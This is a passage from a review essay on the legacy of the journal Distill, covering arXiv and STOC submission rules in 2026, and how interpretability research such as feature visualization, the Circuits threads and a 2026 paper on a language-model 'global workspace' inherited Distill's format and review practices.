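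The arithmetic holds only if the right people would take the job. A Distill editor had to understand current research, have a good eye for design, and be willing to spend most of the week on other people's articles. Researchers with those skills generally want to do research instead. Hiring junior staff wouldn't help quickly, because somebody with the original editors' taste would have to train them, and for the first several months that could easily take longer than editing the articles alone.

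Paying full-time staff would probably have solved the burnout and the slow reviews, but it would not have addressed two of the editors' other reasons. Authors would still have had to put in their own 100 hours, and if the editors were right about institutions, a journal with paid staff would have changed no more minds than a volunteer one. Nobody has tried running such a journal with paid staff, so it is unknown whether that would have been enough. In 2025, Oderinwale could not point to a successor.

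### Self-publication and the rules of 2026

The editors expected most articles to move to self-publication, on standalone websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". A standalone site can be a neutral venue for authors from several institutions, which had been one of Distill's attractions. The editors' example of self-publication was David Ha's team, which used the Distill template for its article on world models, in which a program learns a simulation of its surroundings. Some interpretability groups have since published in a similar way on their own websites.

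The Distill editors pointed out that many authors already get feedback informally by sending drafts to colleagues. This is faster than journal review because the author organises it, and more helpful because the colleague isn't deciding whether to publish the paper. But it depends on knowing the right colleagues. The editors acknowledged that journals can give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, but suspected that journals did this badly. They offered no alternative for those researchers.

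The editors also listed filtering among the benefits of peer review, since it saves readers from papers that aren't worth their time. They questioned whether journals were good at catching errors, helping junior researchers and promoting fairness, but did not discuss filtering again. This omission was minor in 2021, but it matters much more now that AI tools can produce a plausible paper quickly.

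The editors' main example of successful self-publication was arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review, although volunteer moderators check them first. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that the effort of writing a paper had once set a practical limit on how many a person could submit, and that AI had removed that limit. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improved its moderation.

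Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv was seeing more papers of narrow scope and more "salami papers", which split one study into several publications. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. The cap may not be hard to avoid, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to have their members take turns submitting.

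Avasthi (2026) objected to the principle of a fixed cap. If researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, a cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteers have to check it. Rejected submissions also count towards the cap. This describes the trade-off fairly, but a server that accepted everything would leave the checking to its readers, who are also short of time.

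The cap would hardly affect a Distill author, who would need about two and a half weeks of full-time work for a single article. An earlier rule matters more. According to Gault and Avasthi, in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Distill's category of exposition expressly included reviews. An author can still put such an article on a website, but to post it on arXiv they first need a journal or conference to accept it. The editors had hoped self-publication would end that dependence.

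Authors who publish on their own website face no moderators and no cap, but they lose some of what Distill arranged for them. Oderinwale noted that Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs in journals, and that a DOI requires fees, stable hosting and continued upkeep of the article's records. These burdens are modest for a company with its own research site, but they give a student with one good explanation a reason to want a publisher.

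STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded to the same pressure by requiring a video with every submission to its 2027 edition. In 20 to 30 minutes, at least one author, visible on screen, must present the work. The programme committee wrote in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, and that it feared talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. The committee also limited each author to five submissions so that it would have time to discuss the papers properly.

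STOC has moved closer to Distill in the importance it gives to explanation. In its *Call for Papers*, the committee promised to put "substantial weight" on exposition and warned that it might reject an opaque paper without a full review. But Distill wanted clear articles mainly to save readers effort, whereas the video, which readers will never see, is meant to show that the authors understand their work. STOC also publishes every submission and keeps all the reviews confidential, which is the reverse of Distill's practice.

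It isn't entirely clear how much the video counts. The committee described the paper as the main thing under review, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That rule could hurt a strong researcher who speaks badly, and a fluent one could learn to present a proof that an AI system wrote. The instructions do tell authors to focus on substance and exclude production quality from the assessment.

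The new requirements did not keep submissions down. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and the committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, but STOC's public list has 1,665. With a video for each, the 99 committee members would have at least 555 hours to watch, although the rules don't require them to watch any.

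## What interpretability writing took from Distill

Distill's influence is easiest to trace in interpretability, because many of its authors kept working in that field. Their later work builds on ideas from Distill's articles and looks much like them, but it doesn't go through any review like Distill's.

### The ideas in the articles

Activation atlases relied on a technique that Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Researchers had been adjusting images to activate chosen neurons since 2009, but without constraints this mostly produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns closely related to adversarial examples. Most papers on the subject had therefore proposed some constraint to make the images look more natural.

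Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ordered these constraints by strength. With no constraint, the program produces noise. With the strongest, it only searches a collection of real photographs for those that excite the neuron most. Between these extremes, it can penalise fine detail, jitter the image between steps, or use a second model trained to make realistic pictures. Stronger constraints give more natural images, but with a second model it may be unclear which details came from the network under study.

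They preferred optimised images to photographs because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior" from things that merely accompany the causes. If every photograph that excites a neuron shows a boat on water, a person can't tell whether the neuron detects boats or water. But they warned that a single optimised image can mislead too, since it may show only one facet of what a neuron responds to. Their remedy was to make several images at once and reward the program for making them differ, by adding the term

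$$-\sum_{a\neq b}\cos(g_a, g_b),$$

where g_a lists how strongly each pair of the layer's detectors responds together to image a. The cosine is largest when two images produce the same pattern of responses. One neuron seemed from its single image to detect the tops of dogs' heads. The varied images included some without eyes, which suggested that it mainly detected fur, and the photographs that excited it included a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, and the authors took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis.

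Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined these images with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to its answer, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). For a photograph of a labrador, a reader could see that the network had detected floppy ears at a certain spot, and how far this had pushed it towards "labrador retriever". To avoid showing the reader thousands of separate neurons, the team used matrix factorization to sort neurons that respond together into a few groups. They called the interfaces "speculative" and doubted that any existing attribution method was quite right. They had also chosen their network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so other networks might not look as tidy.

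Distill's Circuits thread turned these techniques into a research programme. It opened in March 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits a person can understand, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. The plan was to try to understand each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an algorithm for detecting curves, read from the network's weights, and uses the same principles to build artificial curve detectors by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This supports the account of the algorithm far better than a picture would, because a badly mistaken account would probably have produced detectors that didn't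 work.

Later surveys treat this work as part of the field's foundations, though not always as journal literature. A 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reconstruct a network's computation in detail, lists *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Zoom In* among the most accessible introductions, but describes these introductions as scattered across blogs and lists. Distill's founders had wanted its articles to escape roughly that status. A 2025 survey of the field's open problems follows the thread's basic plan of dividing a network into parts and finding out what each one does. It counts the choice of parts as an open problem, which *Feature Visualization* had raised when it questioned whether single neurons were the right units.

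### The format at Anthropic

In December 2021, five months after the hiatus essay, researchers at the AI company Anthropic started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that applies the circuits approach to language models. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes Anthropic's papers in its course notes as inheriting from the Distill thread. The two threads share a name and some authors. Olah worked on the new thread from its first article, and the interpretability company Goodfire lists both him and Carter among the 27 authors on the thread's 2025 paper on circuit tracing.

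A paper from July 2026 shows how much of the format has lasted. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. They call their method the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the model's internal state h at layer ℓ and position s affects the final layer's state z at that position and every later position u. It then takes the average, written here with angle brackets, over positions and a thousand prompts:

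$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_s} \Big\rangle_{u\ge s}.$$

Applying J_ℓ to an internal state, and then the model's usual step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say. These lists do for a language model roughly what feature visualization did for an image classifier. In one interactive figure, the model is told to count to five and to "introspect deeply", and readers can move through its layers as it counts. The lists include words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

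The article is a long web page with more than fifty numbered figures and eight headed passages on limitations and open questions. It lists by name who worked on the method, experiments, figures and drafting. The authors released their code and raw prompts. The citation notice opens with Distill's wording, "For attribution in academic contexts, please cite this work as". Neither Olah nor Carter is among the 16 authors, who thank Olah for organisational leadership, so the format no longer depends on Distill's founders writing in it.

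Some similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because many journals ask for limitations and author contributions, and interactive figures existed before Distill. The shared authors, the reused name and the citation notice are much better evidence. The notice suggests that someone reused Distill's template or copied from a page that did.

The new thread has also moved away from the short articles of the old one. Distill asked for articles on single circuits or small families of features and presented them as early, exploratory work. Anthropic now puts much of this kind of exploratory work in separate updates. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

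### Invited comments instead of review

Distill had already loosened its review for the Circuits thread. People who had written earlier articles in the thread decided which new ones to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill also planned to publish critical comments by experts alongside the articles. Anthropic kept the practice of publishing comments but has no equivalent of the editor.

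Some Transformer Circuits articles end with a section of comments and replications, which they describe as inspired by the Circuits thread and Distill's 2019 discussion article. This is the clearest documented borrowing from Distill's review experiments. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) examines the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons. Its team invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the work. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved a small case exactly and found a type of solution that the team hadn't realised was possible without correlated features.

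Comments like these can change later research. In 2023 Neel Nanda replicated another of the thread's articles, which used an autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activity into simpler features. More than half of his features almost never fired, and nearly all of these were copies of one another. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic followed up on his observation by investigating why large autoencoders waste so much of their capacity. Anthropic's researchers also found a software bug behind one diagram in the thread's first article, published the wrong and corrected versions, and explained how their interpretation had changed.

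*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects three invited outside commentaries on the paper. In one, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss global workspace theory, which they helped to develop. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They had several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's authors while the paper was still changing, which they say was "partly in response to our queries".

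Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper had not shown information entering the model's workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way seen in brains. They suggested showing the model an image at a series of contrasts and checking whether the workspace switched on at a threshold. In a passage marked as a later addition, they report new analyses that used ambiguous material instead, in which early layers represented the ambiguity and later layers quickly settled on one reading. They also thought 25 concepts were a lot for the workspace to hold, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. Further analysis indicated those concepts formed about six coherent ideas. A demanding journal reviewer might have asked for the same experiments.

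The other commentators were less persuaded on some points. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, found the case for a global workspace inconclusive. The paper uses average scores to identify parts of the model that carry workspace information particularly well, and they pointed out that a high average could hide parts that carry only fragments. Nanda reproduced the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was convinced that models store intermediate steps in some kind of working memory, but not of every detail about its structure, and he took no strong view on the comparison with consciousness.

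These are serious comments, and the critical ones appeared in full, but the authors chose the commentators. Dehaene and Naccache had an obvious interest in a result that supported their theory, and Nanda had worked on the thread's first article. All seven commentators are among the 23 outside readers whom Gurnee and colleagues thank for feedback on earlier versions. An editor might have chosen much the same people, since few others know the subject as well, but would probably also have looked for someone who rejects the theory.

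None of the commentators could vote on publication. The acknowledgements credit three people with helping to review the paper and another with helping to publish it, but mention no editor. Anthropic can presumably stop a paper internally, but outsiders would see no record of the decision.

Interpretability researchers can still have their work reviewed by a journal. The 2025 survey of open problems appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which publishes its reviews on OpenReview, a website for hosting peer review. An action editor chooses the reviewers and decides whether to accept the paper. The journal asks whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, so it doesn't require a significant advance, as Distill did. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a circuit in a transformer, the type of network behind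 most language models. It was submitted to *PLoS One* on 2 September 2025 and accepted on 16 December. *PLoS One* publishes the editor's name, the reviews and the authors' replies with the article.

| Venue | Who chooses the outside readers | Who can turn a paper down | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill, ordinary articles | An editor | The editor | Reports on published articles |
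| Distill's Circuits thread | Not specified | Earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagree | Articles and expert comments |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | The authors | No outside editor or reviewer | Invited comments, on some papers |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research | An action editor | The action editor | Reports, replies and decision |
| *PLoS One* | An editor | The editor | Reports and replies on published articles |

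The public reports in the last two rows resemble Distill's, but open review is older than Distill, and both journals could have adopted it without Distill's example. No source shows that any other journal, conference or research group adopted Distill's reviewer worksheet.

### When pictures outrun the evidence

*Zoom In* acknowledged that interpretability had no agreed way to evaluate its methods. Some researchers wanted a benchmark and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred to work like biologists, making falsifiable claims about particular circuits. But feature visualization rests partly on the claim that its images help people understand what makes a neuron respond, which a user study can test directly.

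Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would excite a given unit of InceptionV1 more strongly. Some participants first saw optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Others saw photographs that excited the unit, or variations on these, and one group saw no examples. If optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do, people who have studied them should be better at predicting how covering part of a photograph affects the unit.

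Participants chose correctly about 60 percent of the time without examples, where guessing would give 50, and about 67 percent with optimised images. Other kinds of example helped almost as much, at 66 to 67 percent, so the experiment found no sign of the special advantage that the 2017 article had claimed for optimisation. In an earlier study, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two whole photographs would excite a unit more. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with optimised images as examples and 92 percent with photographs as examples.

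These experiments gave people good reason to be less confident when judging what a neuron does from its optimised image alone. The images can still be useful, because covering a square is only one way to change a photograph, and a researcher can check an optimised image against real photographs, as *Feature Visualization* had done with the fur detector.

Later tests were also discouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on units from nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder. GoogLeNet, which had been picked for study in Distill for its unusually meaningful neurons, was therefore a poor guide to how interpretable bigger and more accurate networks would be.

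In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned whether feature visualization's images were faithful at all. They built networks that behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary, unrelated pictures under feature visualization. This shows that the method can be fooled, but the networks had been rigged to fool it. It is more worrying that ordinary networks processed optimised images quite differently from natural ones through many of their layers, so an optimised image can excite the right neuron by a route that photographs seldom use. Fel and colleagues (2023) responded to a related weakness by forcing optimised images to keep the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. For modern networks, the resulting pictures look much more natural and are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily faithful.

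Three questions in Distill's worksheet are directly relevant to this problem: how well the evidence supports the claims, how critically the authors assess their limitations, and how easily someone could falsify the results. The first could have led a reviewer of *Feature Visualization* to ask for a comparison with photographs on a task that people might fail. The reviewers didn't necessarily miss anything, though. The article predates the August 2018 review policy, so they may never have used the worksheet, and it acknowledges several ways its images could mislead. A reviewer could also reasonably have accepted a promising method before anyone had designed the right test.

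Real examples can also mislead. Anthropic's researchers often name a language model's features after the text that activates them most strongly, as with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader objected that such names give "a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A name based on the strongest examples can miss the weaker ones, which may account for most of the feature's activity.

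The word lists in the 2026 paper are just as easy to over-interpret, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model actually uses the concepts that the lens shows. On multi-step reasoning problems, removing the lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the directions found by two older methods. Swapping one concept for another often changed the answer to match. Nanda found this sort of evidence compelling, partly because follow-up experiments had addressed a simpler explanation he had considered. In the tests on Qwen, though, he found some prompts where swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, as expected if the simpler explanation were right.

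One of the paper's most striking examples has weaker support. The researchers told a model to copy out a sentence while not thinking about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested 40 concepts this way. The concept often appeared in the word lists anyway, together with "damn" and words related to failure. "Damn" appeared in 93 percent of trials and the failure words in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent for a version of the model without the later training that turns it into an assistant. They tentatively suggested that the model was assessing its own thinking, but called this speculative because the instruction not to think about something might produce the same words whether or not the model fails.
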